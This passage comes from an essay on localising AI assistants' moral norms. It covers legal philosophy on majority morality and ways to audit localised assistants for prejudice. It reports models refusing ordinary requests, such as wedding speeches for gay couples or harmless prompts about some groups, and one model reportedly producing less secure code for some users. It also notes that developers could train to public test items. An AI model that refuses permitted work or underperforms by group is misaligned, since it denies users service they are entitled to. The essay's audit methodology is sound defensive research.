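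Devlin added other restraints. He thought a majority's dislike was not enough without "a real feeling of reprobation", that the law should be slow to act on new moral questions, and that it should respect privacy where possible. But if people calmly judged homosexuality so abominable that its mere presence was an offence, he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it. He was not eager to punish gay men himself. In his evidence to the Wolfenden Committee, quoted in the New York Review of Books, he said he could not recall ever sending anyone to prison in such a case.

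The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had confused two kinds of morality. *Positive morality* is the moral opinions that a group actually holds, and *critical morality* is the moral opinions that people can defend with reasons. Positive morality may rest on ignorance or prejudice, and its popularity does not justify it. Hart also asked for evidence that societies fall apart when they tolerate private immorality, and doubted that there was any. He added that some societies might not deserve to survive, and that if a society existed mainly to persecute a racial minority, its collapse could be an improvement.

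England legalised private sex between men in 1967, and its society did not collapse. Still, Hart did not end the argument. According to *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half of the contributors to a law journal's 2013 special issue for the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book on the subject thought Devlin had the better case. A modern defender of Devlin doesn't have to predict collapse. People may reasonably care about the moral climate in which they bring up their children, and an assistant that millions of them consult every day is part of that climate. But gay teenagers live in the same climate, so this concern is a reason to consider the majority's wishes but not to treat them as decisive.

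### Dworkin's test for prejudice

In 1966 the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a different answer to Devlin. He accepted that a community's morality should count, but denied that every widespread feeling is a moral conviction. He argued that people who claim a conviction must be able to give a reason for it. He disqualified reasons that rest on prejudice, personal aversion, factual claims without decent evidence, or repeating what others believe.

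Consider how this would apply to a local norm against helping anyone celebrate a same-sex wedding. Residents might defend it in these ways:

| Reason given | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| "Gay men aren't real men." | No. It treats people as inferior because of what they are, not because of anything they have done. |
| "The thought of it makes me sick." | No. It reports a feeling without explaining why the wedding is wrong. |
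| "Children who go to the wedding will turn gay." | No. It is a factual claim without evidence. |
| "Everyone here knows it's wrong." | No. It only repeats other people's opinion. |
| "My faith teaches that marriage joins a man and a woman, and I don't go to the weddings of divorced people either." | Probably, because it appeals to a principle and applies it consistently. |

Disgust does not seem to be a moral reason in itself. As *objectivity in law and morality* (2014), a blog post on Dworkin's argument, points out, we expect someone who calls an action sickening to say why. If they just keep repeating it, we start to suspect an obsession or a phobia. The post allows that religious reasons may have a special place, which matters in countries where most people would give a religious reason.

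So some of the opposition in Durban would pass Dworkin's test and some would not. The test can identify opinions that deserve no deference, but it can't show that an assistant should impose the others on people who don't share them. The believer in the last row has a good reason to stay away from the wedding, but that is not a reason for the groom's sister to go without a speech.

A language model could apply parts of the test by interviewing residents. It could, for example, ask someone who cites scripture against gay weddings whether they also object to divorce. It would probably be best at catching factual errors and borrowed opinions. Prejudice would be harder to catch, because Dworkin relied on his own society's conventions about which reasons are unacceptable, and a model would have to get its conventions from its training data and raters. People also learn which reasons sound respectable,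 so a man who feels only disgust may tell the interviewer that he is worried about children.

Dworkin thought legislators should examine the arguments people made in newspapers, speeches and letters, and discount the bad ones, without having to question every citizen. A model can read far more of these arguments than any legislator. But the people who write letters are not typical, as the complaints to the FCC showed, and many residents may have better reasons than those they see in print. A developer could therefore use such a review to reject a norm whose public defenders have only poor arguments, but should not treat it as proof that everyone who holds the norm is prejudiced.

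### Palmore and the effects of other people's bias

Officials can also give way to a prejudice they don't share, because they expect other people to act on it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) concerned a white couple, Linda and Anthony Sidoti, who divorced in Florida in 1980. Linda received custody of their three-year-old daughter. The following year Anthony asked for custody because Linda was living with a Black man, Clarence Palmore, whom she married soon afterwards.

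The Florida judge found that both parents were devoted, that both homes were adequate and that Palmore was respectable. The judge also held that Anthony's resentment did not justify moving Melanie. But a court counsellor had called Linda's way of life "unacceptable to the father and to society", and the judge gave Anthony custody, predicting that Melanie would suffer "social stigmatization" once she reached school age if she stayed with Linda.

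The Supreme Court reversed the decision unanimously. Chief Justice Burger, who had also written *Miller*, accepted that Melanie might face real pressures. He wrote that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". He cited a 1917 case in which the Court struck down a Kentucky law that stopped Black people from buying homes in white neighbourhoods, despite its defenders' claim that it would prevent racial conflict.

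A well-meaning developer could easily reason like the Florida judge and build an assistant that steers a gay couple away from a public wedding because the neighbours could be hostile, or leaves same-sex couples out of a hotel's advertisements to spare them abuse. Burger's rule suggests that the assistant may warn the couple, who may want to know about the neighbours, but should help them just as fully if they go ahead. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing why the neighbours are hostile, and it still holds if a survey shows that almost all of them are.

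The rule also has gaps. It binds governments, including state courts, so a company would have to adopt it by choice. It was easy to apply in *Palmore* because American law already treated racial distinctions with great suspicion and because the Florida judge was candid about the role of race in his decision. The justices noted that the outcome would have been different if Linda had married a white man of similar respectability. They would have found it much harder to overrule a judge who had written only about the child's "stability".

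### Small communities and large ones

A local majority's power also depends on how large an area counts as local. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison argued that majorities can oppress others more easily in small societies. A small society has fewer distinct interests, so most of its people are more likely to share a motive for mistreating the rest, and they can more easily act together. Madison was thinking partly of debtors who wanted to cancel their debts, but he also applied the argument to religious sects.

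Jeffrey Dudgeon's case fits Madison's argument well, since he lost in Northern Ireland and won before a court that covers much of Europe. The FCC's record fits it less well, because the FCC's standard covers the whole United States and it still excused swearing by soldiers but not by blues musicians. The argument works when prejudices differ from place to place, so that no single prejudice has majority support overall. Replacing a town's standard with the nation's would hardly help a gay man in Nigeria. Madison also thought distance would make it harder for a hostile majority to organise, but email has removed much of that difficulty.

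The American legal scholar Heather Gerken has argued that critics of local power overlook what it can do for minorities. A group that always loses national votes may be a majority in one city, where it can govern instead of asking others for protection. Gerken calls this "dissenting by deciding". In February 2004, for example, San Francisco began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples rather than only protesting against the California law that did not allow them to marry. For a few weeks, the city showed the rest of the country what same-sex marriage looked like. The state's highest court declared about 4,000 of the marriages void that August.

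This helps only groups that live close together. Suppose a country has ten districts of 100,000 people each, and a minority makes up a tenth of the population. If 60,000 of its members live in one district, they are a majority there and can set the local standard. The other 40,000 make up about 4% of the remaining nine districts and have to follow the standards set there. If the minority is spread evenly, it makes up 10% of every district and can't set the standard in any of them. Drawing smaller districts doesn't help if the group is still evenly spread.

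Many religious and ethnic minorities have towns or neighbourhoods of their own, but disabled people generally don't, and most gay people grow up in families and towns where nearly everyone else is straight. Some move to places like San Francisco as adults, but a fifteen-year-old can't. Localising an assistant to ever smaller areas may therefore greatly help a concentrated religious minority without helping a gay teenager in that community, who might have been better off with the national standard.

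The community that sets an AI system's standards doesn't have to be local, though. Gay people across a country could share one assistant and set its standards together, which would give a scattered group some of what San Francisco gave its residents. But this works only for tools that people choose for themselves. It would not change how a hotel's assistant handles a booking from two men, or how a labour official's assistant summarises a migrant's complaint.

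### Kazeev and Phan's floor

Researchers disagree about how much of an AI system's morality a community should be able to set. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop treating popular values as the target. They say an assistant should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful even when doing otherwise would produce a better result.

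Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan would let developers localise freely. An assistant should adapt its language and manners, and work out which country's contract law a user means. It should also respect differences in priorities, such as how much people rely on their families in old age. They object only to copying values that breach the floor. In Iraq and Lebanon, for example, fewer than half of survey respondents said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. An assistant that followed local opinion there might help people pay bribes.

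They also cite an estimate that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent punishment at home in a given month, although only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. An assistant that copied common practice would therefore be harsher than most adults think necessary. Kazeev and Phan think a system that faithfully reproduces every group's majority opinion doesn't remove bias but offers a choice of biases.

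The floor would help the woman in Durban because it measures competence by the user's own goal, and she wants a good speech. It might not protect her from a cautious company, though. Kazeev and Phan point out that refusing a request satisfies every constraint. They want refusal to be a last resort, but an assistant that refused her would still be accurate, honest and lawful.

The floor gives less protection to people who aren't using the assistant. Suppose a landlord, in a country with no law against it, asks for an advertisement worded to put off gay tenants. The advertisement could be truthful, legal and exactly what the landlord wanted. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers should keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests. The floor doesn't include equal treatment, so any protection for the tenants would have to come from those limits.

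The line Kazeev and Phan draw between legitimate and unacceptable differences has a similar problem. They count a difference as legitimate if no outside benchmark shows that one side is right and an assistant could adopt either side without breaching the floor. But they also say that gender roles have no outside benchmark, so advice that wives should give up work might count as legitimate, although they plainly don't want an assistant to reproduce misogyny.

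### A moral threshold, or a negotiated one

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a floor with more moral content. The system would first learn a universal threshold that rules out certain arguments. A community could then add its own traditions, religious texts or professional codes, as long as these met the threshold. A country could rank merit above equality, or a high-crime area could give up some privacy for safety. But the system would reject a preference for discriminating against a religious minority, or a claim that undocumented immigrants have no basic rights.

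Yaacov would teach the threshold by training the system on moral philosophy that rejects relativism, and then on cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion. For instance, loyalty to one's compatriots is a legitimate value, but people can use it to excuse excluding foreigners. The threshold resembles Dworkin's test because it screens the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

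Yaacov's threshold handles the landlord better than Kazeev and Phan's floor does. But the threshold depends heavily on who selects the philosophy, and Yaacov leaves open whose moral judgments the system should learn local values from. The proposal is also only a design, so nobody yet knows how reliably a trained model would distinguish loyalty from exclusion.

In Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, by contrast, what counts as appropriate among strangers depends on what the community's members conventionally approve and disapprove of, and an AI system would learn it from their approval and disapproval. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that reasonable people would all accept the same ethics if they had enough time and information.

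The 2025 paper says that communities should shape their AI systems "while respecting broader societal constraints", and that the company behind the underlying model should keep basic safety limits. In the earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues describe several levels of control, in which users adjust an assistant within limits set by communities, companies and governments. The main difference from Yaacov is that people negotiate these limits and can revise them, rather than deriving them from moral philosophy.

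Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and say that a healthy society must often manage such claims rather than simply reject them. Societies do this through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. This describes how the dispute might end peacefully, but not what the couple should get. The couple can usually find another baker, but a whole region may use the same AI assistant. A small, scattered minority also has little bargaining power when everyone negotiates the limits.

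### Whose floor, and whose law

The obvious objection to any floor is that it comes from a particular culture. Leibo and colleagues argue that apparently neutral principles, such as fairness or avoiding harm, carry assumptions from the moral tradition of whoever writes them. They add that people can't easily tell which of their own rules other cultures share, because breaking a local custom can feel as wrong as breaking a nearly universal rule.

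Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of it is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself estimates to be true, and lawfulness by how predictably officials apply the rules. This is persuasive for accuracy, since a vaccine works equally well whatever local people believe. It is weaker for competence, because somebody has to choose which results matter. Leibo and colleagues would dispute even the argument about accuracy, because they regard standards of evidence as cultural norms too.

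A rule's effect on the people who live under it matters more than where the rule came from. Following the majority is itself a moral choice, and the majority's norms are not always local in origin. Nigeria's ban on gay sex, for example, goes back to British colonial law. The people a minimum standard protects are usually local too, so a rule that stops an assistant from insulting gay Nigerians doesn't impose foreign values on Nigeria in any simple sense.

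A commitment to lawfulness raises a harder problem, because the law itself may discriminate. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2023 report that 67 countries criminalised consensual gay sex and that roughly a dozen could impose the death penalty for it. They answer that lawfulness means predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obedience to every statute. For an assistant, it mainly rules out helping with things like bribery and faked evidence. If a law requires the assistant to leave something out, the developer should read the law narrowly and tell users about the omission. If a law requires it to state a falsehood, no answer can meet the floor, so the developer has to comply anyway or leave the country.

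That deals reasonably well with laws about what an assistant may say, but it doesn't help much with laws about what users may do. Suppose two men in Nigeria ask how they can live together without attracting police attention. Predictable laws are valuable, but a government that consistently enforces a clear, public ban on gay sex is still persecuting the men it sends to prison.

A developer can solve part of this problem by ranking some protections above local law, as OpenAI does with its red-line principles. Yaacov's threshold would presumably have the same effect, since a discriminatory preference does not become justified when a parliament adopts it. But a company or a philosopher then decides which laws are too unjust to follow, with no mandate from the people who live under them. The developer can keep that power small by limiting what the assistant does to people. An assistant that refuses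 to help the police find the two men has not overturned Nigerian law or taught anyone to break it. Whether it should also help the men avoid arrest is harder to decide, and neither a rule about predictability nor a ban on helping with persecution settles it.

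## How prejudice in a localised system could be detected

A rule that an assistant must treat gay couples like anyone else protects nobody unless someone can tell when the assistant breaks it. The woman in Durban can't. She sees one refusal, and doesn't know whether a groom marrying a woman would have got his speech, or whether the global version of the assistant would have written hers. An auditor can find out by making the same request many times and changing one detail. For an assistant localised for South Africa, the audit could go like this:

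1. Ask people who know the country which groups face hostility or neglect there, and in what situations.
2. With their help, write several hundred ordinary requests, each in two versions that differ only in the group mentioned. This is a *paired test*.
3. Give all the requests to both the global and the localised assistant, in every language that users are likely to write in.
4. Have members of the minority judge the answers, without telling them which assistant wrote which.
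5. Work out what norm the localised answers imply, and compare it with a survey of residents' private views.

### Choosing the groups

Auditors who take their list of groups to test from American research will miss many of the people at risk. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepal, notes that a widely used English-language test leaves out caste, indigeneity and regional religious practices. Prejudice can also be based on where someone comes from. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) found that six models ranked people from China's 34 provincial-level regions in fairly similar orders, and that this bias also affected the models' decisions about them.

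Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, compiled a list of 270 marginalised groups and 60 dominant ones from Britain, the United States, Germany, Egypt and 21 other Arab countries. They warn that a group's size is a poor guide to its need for protection. Germany's 2.5 million refugees are marginalised, while its Danes, who number only about 50,000, are not. In Syria the Alawites, a small religious minority, held power until December 2024.

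They then tested 23 models, many of them small or old. Most of the German models linked abusive statements more strongly with Arab, Afghan and Syrian refugees than with Germans, but some linked such statements less strongly with Ukrainians than with Germans. An auditor who treated refugees as one group would have missed this difference.

Many tests check whether a model finds a prejudiced sentence more likely than a matching one. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) pairs "LGBTQ people are sinful" with "Heterosexual people are sinful". Pairs built around local stereotypes can miss little-known peoples. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) kept a pair only if at least three of five native speakers recognised the stereotype, which excluded peoples whom few Indonesians know much about. They therefore added a second test,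 in which models chose between a good and a bad trait for people from 336 groups and institutions, including 81 ethnic groups and 29 religions. One model called the Korowai, a marginalised people from Papua, "lawless" and the much more numerous Sundanese "law-abiding".

Local experts can catch mistakes in lists of stereotypes. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) describes a panel of 20 schoolteachers, university staff and native speakers who reviewed 27 Indian identity groups and the stereotypes about them. The researchers removed items that confused caste with ethnicity. But teachers and academics may overlook the same prejudices as the majority, so the panel should include members of the groups. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) is a Dutch adaptation of an English test based on prejudices that LGBTQ+ people had reported. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports what LGBTQ+ people said about using chatbots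 for advice on topics such as isolation at work and sexually transmitted infections. A chatbot might respond to such requests by moralising or refusing to help. An auditor would learn more from testing these requests than from asking the assistant what it thinks of gay people.

### A paired test in numbers

Suppose the auditor writes 400 requests for help with things couples do, such as wedding speeches, hotel bookings and meeting a partner's parents. Each request has two versions, one about a man and a woman and one about two men.

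| Assistant | Refusals, man and woman | Refusals, two men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 1 point |
| Localised | 12 of 400 (3%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 8 points |

Some of the localised assistant's 8-point gap could be chance. The usual 95% interval for a gap between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each from n requests, is

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

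With 0.03, 0.11 and 400, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so the true gap probably lies between 4.5 and 11.5 points. The global assistant's 1-point gap could easily be due to chance. Localisation seems to have added about 7 points, give or take 4.

The auditor can learn more from the pairing, which this formula ignores. Suppose the localised assistant refused both versions of eight requests, refused 36 requests only when they concerned two men, and refused four only when they concerned a man and a woman. If the couple's sex made no difference, the 40 requests refused in only one version would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, and a split as uneven as 36 to 4 would occur less than once in a million tries. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

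The calculation assumes 400 separately written requests. If the auditor wrote only 40 and used each one ten times with different names, the answers to each request would resemble one another and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated.

### Refusals and careless work

Many auditors discard refusals before they score answers for bias, because a one-line refusal contains little to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that this can hide differences in how often a model refuses questions about different groups. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. On questions about attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting the person a room, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about practical decisions, such as housing assistance, it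 refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

Kashif and colleagues then gave the refusals to seven scoring tools, including word lists and AI judges. None identified the gap. Several scored polite refusals as unbiased, so including the refusals made North Koreans look better treated. HurtLex, a list of offensive words, seemed to detect the gap only because it contains "can", which the software found in "I can't". An AI judge that sees one answer at a time can't detect that a model refuses one group more often, so the auditor has to count refusals by group.

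Software can miscount refusals. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed twenty of Llama's refusals, which used a curly one. That mistake alone would have lowered the ratio of North Korean to American refusals on practical decisions from 1.76 to 1.15. Researchers can check such software by hand, as *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) did with 504 answers.

A system can also serve a group badly without refusing. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write software and added details irrelevant to the task. It ran 50 tasks in 121 variations, five times each, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without such details, 19% of the replies had security flaws, Lawfare reports. When the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet,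 27.2% had severe flaws. When the software was for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time.

The test doesn't show that DeepSeek intended any of this. But an engineer in Tibet who received working code would have no reason to suspect that someone elsewhere had received safer code. An auditor of a localised assistant should therefore also test how well it does tasks that have nothing to do with morals.

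### Prejudice, law or risk

The 8-point gap shows that the assistant treats the couples differently, but not why. To test whether it is following the law or public opinion, the auditor can compare refusals in South Africa, where the law on same-sex marriage is more permissive than public opinion, with refusals in Italy, where the reverse is true. If the assistant refuses more speeches for South African users than for Italian ones, it is probably following opinion. In a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality, the auditor can compare requests that the ban might cover with ones it clearly doesn't, such as a restaurant booking for two men, because the developer can't attribute refusals of the latter to the law.

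In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) used a different method to distinguish descriptions of the law from reluctance to affirm a right. They asked seven models whether people from 205 national and stateless groups should have basic rights, such as the right to return to their country. They counted an answer as hedging if it introduced an opposing view, but not if it only described how well the law protected the right. In four models, hedging varied significantly by group. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged on at least one right for 28.6% of the groups.

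Javed and colleagues also report that a group's identity mattered more than whether it was stateless or its country was in conflict. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because with 205 groups their measure of association would be about 0.2 by chance even if a model treated all groups alike, and several models scored close to that.

A difference in risk can also produce a gap. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests and 60% of hateful ones, whichever group they concern. If 20% of the test requests about Christians are hateful and 50% of those about Jews are, the model will refuse 16% of the first set and 32.5% of the second. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of requests:

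adjusted rate = (refusal rate for harmless requests × their overall share) + (refusal rate for hateful requests × their overall share).

If the two sets are the same size, both groups' adjusted rates are about 24%, and the apparent bias disappears. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models and found that the correction changed some refusal rates by one or two points but could not account for refusals of harmless prompts. A small Llama 3.1 model refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, and a related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

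Refusing hateful requests about a group more often may protect that group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as a request for an article calling the group unfit for some job. Models generally refused more often when the targets were transgender people, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans than when they were men, Christians or Americans. An auditor should therefore report refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests separately. An assistant that had absorbed a local prejudice might refuse more requests for wedding speeches for gay couples but fewer requests for insults about them, and these changes could cancel out in a combined refusal rate.

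Some caution reflects danger to the user. Two men planning to live together in Nigeria, for example, may want a warning about the police. To check whether danger explains an assistant's caution, the auditor can ask about the same couple planning a wedding in Amsterdam, where that danger is absent. The auditor can also ask about a different couple in danger, such as a Hindu and a Muslim whose families have threatened them. If the assistant warns that couple but still helps them fully, and refuses to help the two men, danger does not explain the refusal.

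### Testing in more than one language

An audit in English may reveal little about how a system responds to users who write in another language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete 4,900 sentences about social groups in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Its overall rate of stereotyped completions was similar in both languages, at 43.4% and 44.8%, but for race and ethnicity the rate was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili. The stereotype figures are less certain than the refusal count, because an AI judge classified the answers and the Swahili prompts contained translation errors.

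Models also avoid different minorities in different languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rewrite hateful text without the hate, a task they should accept. In Chinese, text about sexual orientation was among the kinds they most often refused, while they seldom refused text about religion. In French, they most often refused text about culture, personal characteristics and politics.

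Refusals can distort comparisons of opinions too. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Mistral model voted yes on 17% of political questions in German and 82% in Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no would lower its yes rate to about 48%. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent, giving the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 97.9% of the questions.

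The language a model reasons in may matter more than the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that switching the reasoning language between English and Chinese shifted moral judgments about twice as much as switching the language of the question. An auditor should vary the two separately where the system allows it.

Scoring tools also work less well outside English. HurtLex has 3,360 English entries but only 1,147 Arabic ones, and Elsafoury and Hartmann found English words among the Arabic entries. An Arabic answer may therefore appear free of prejudice because the tool doesn't detect an insult. Elsafoury and Hartmann also found unusually low bias scores in Arabic models for non-binary people and for Ahmadis, a Muslim minority. They suspect that these groups appear so rarely in Arabic news that the models have learned little about them,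 good or bad.

### Asking members of the minority

Judges from the affected minority can say whether each answer did what the user asked, whether it was demeaning and what it left out. A gay reader will probably notice if an answer calls the groom's husband a "friend", while an auditor counting refusals may not. An AI model playing a gay South African would be a poor substitute for a human judge. *Unequal Voices* (2025) warns that such simulated people may misrepresent large parts of the population.

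A general survey contains too few members of a small minority to replace these judges. If a group makes up 3% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people includes about 30 of them. If half of those 30 found an answer demeaning, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/30), or about 18 points, so the true share in the group could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Even if all 30 objected, they would change the national result by only 3 points, roughly the margin of error of the whole survey. The World Values Survey data that Zhang and colleagues used had 80 people per country, so a 3% minority would be two or three people.

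A separate sample of 400 group members reduces the margin of error to about 5 percentage points. But finding them at random would mean contacting more than 13,000 people, even if everyone answered honestly. Researchers can recruit much more cheaply through community organisations or by asking participants to invite friends. People recruited this way are likely to be more open about their identity and better connected than the rest of the group, and the 5-point margin doesn't account for that difference.

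### The norm behind the answers

The auditor can ask a model to estimate local opinion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives a suitable prompt for estimating the share of adults in Argentina in 2017 who would choose each point on a scale from 1 (homosexuality is never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The auditor can compare the model's estimate with the actual survey results, and then with how the assistant treats gay couples.

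If the assistant acts on an estimate of local opinion that is harsher than the survey results, it has misjudged the community, and better data may help. Better data won't help if the estimate is accurate and the assistant still refuses the speeches. An assistant can estimate local opinion accurately and still serve both couples equally well. The auditor should also check the majority choice rate, in case the assistant expresses the most common opinion more often than residents do.

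The survey question has to match the behaviour under test. *WinoQueer-NL* notes that 95% of Dutch people say they accept homosexuality, but 42% report discomfort at seeing two men show affection. A developer could justify different assistant behaviour depending on which figure they cited. For the wedding speech, the closest question is whether residents think other people should be able to get help writing one. This resembles the question in Canada's old tolerance test.

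### What an audit can miss

A paired test can't find something the assistant leaves out of both versions. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions by asking 1,125 Americans whether they would expect answers to various personal and ethical questions to mention religion, and then putting 150 of the questions to 27 models. Only about 8% of the models' answers mentioned religion.

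That figure exaggerates the problem, because Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions, out of 343, on which expectations and answers differed most. People may also expect something that a good answer doesn't need. Many participants, for example, expected an answer to "How old is the universe?" to mention religion. And the survey couldn't show what members of small faiths expect, since a group with 2% of the participants would have supplied fewer than one rating per question. Still, an auditor could use the same approach by asking gay South Africans, before showing them any answers, what good advice on coming out should include.

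In a country that prosecutes gay people, a list of 400 gay participants would endanger everyone on it. Auditors can collect opinions anonymously or ask people who have emigrated, though emigrants may not know what life there is like now. The paired test needs no participants, so auditors should rely on it more in such places.

If the test sentences are public, a developer can also train an assistant to respond correctly to them without changing how it responds to other requests. Auditors should therefore keep some test requests secret, replace them regularly and mention the group indirectly, for example through a husband's name. They should report each group's refusal rate as well as the gap between groups, because an assistant that refused to write wedding speeches for anyone would have no gap.

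Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a version that only government staff can use. When a labour official's chatbot summarises the migrant builder's complaint, neither the builder nor a researcher can see how it would have summarised the same complaint from a citizen.

### Disclosure, appeals and outside access

Under OpenAI's disclosure commitments, a user of the ordinary ChatGPT would learn when something had been removed from an answer for legal reasons, but a single notice can't reveal a pattern. Kashif and colleagues recommend that auditors publish refusal rates by group alongside bias scores. Developers could publish both for each localised version, along with the instructions that make it differ from the global one, so that auditors would know what to test.

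An appeal could include a small paired test. If the groom's sister challenged a refusal, the developer could run her request again with a bride in place of her brother's husband, and have a person compare the results. The ruling should apply to everyone who makes a similar request. Otherwise users would have to contest one refusal after another, as Little Sisters had to do with seizures. Appeals can't replace an audit, because organised groups can flood an appeals system as they flooded the FCC, and people who don't know that a chatbot has affected them won't appeal.

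Outside access would help those people most. Independent researchers need to be able to compare the global and localised versions using questions the developer hasn't chosen. For a government version, the developer could require in the contract that an inspector have access. The inspector could submit invented complaints that differ only in the worker's nationality, compare the system's summaries and publish the size of any gap without revealing government documents. If the government refused, the developer would know that nobody outside could check how the system treats people like the builder, and could decide whether to supply it anyway.
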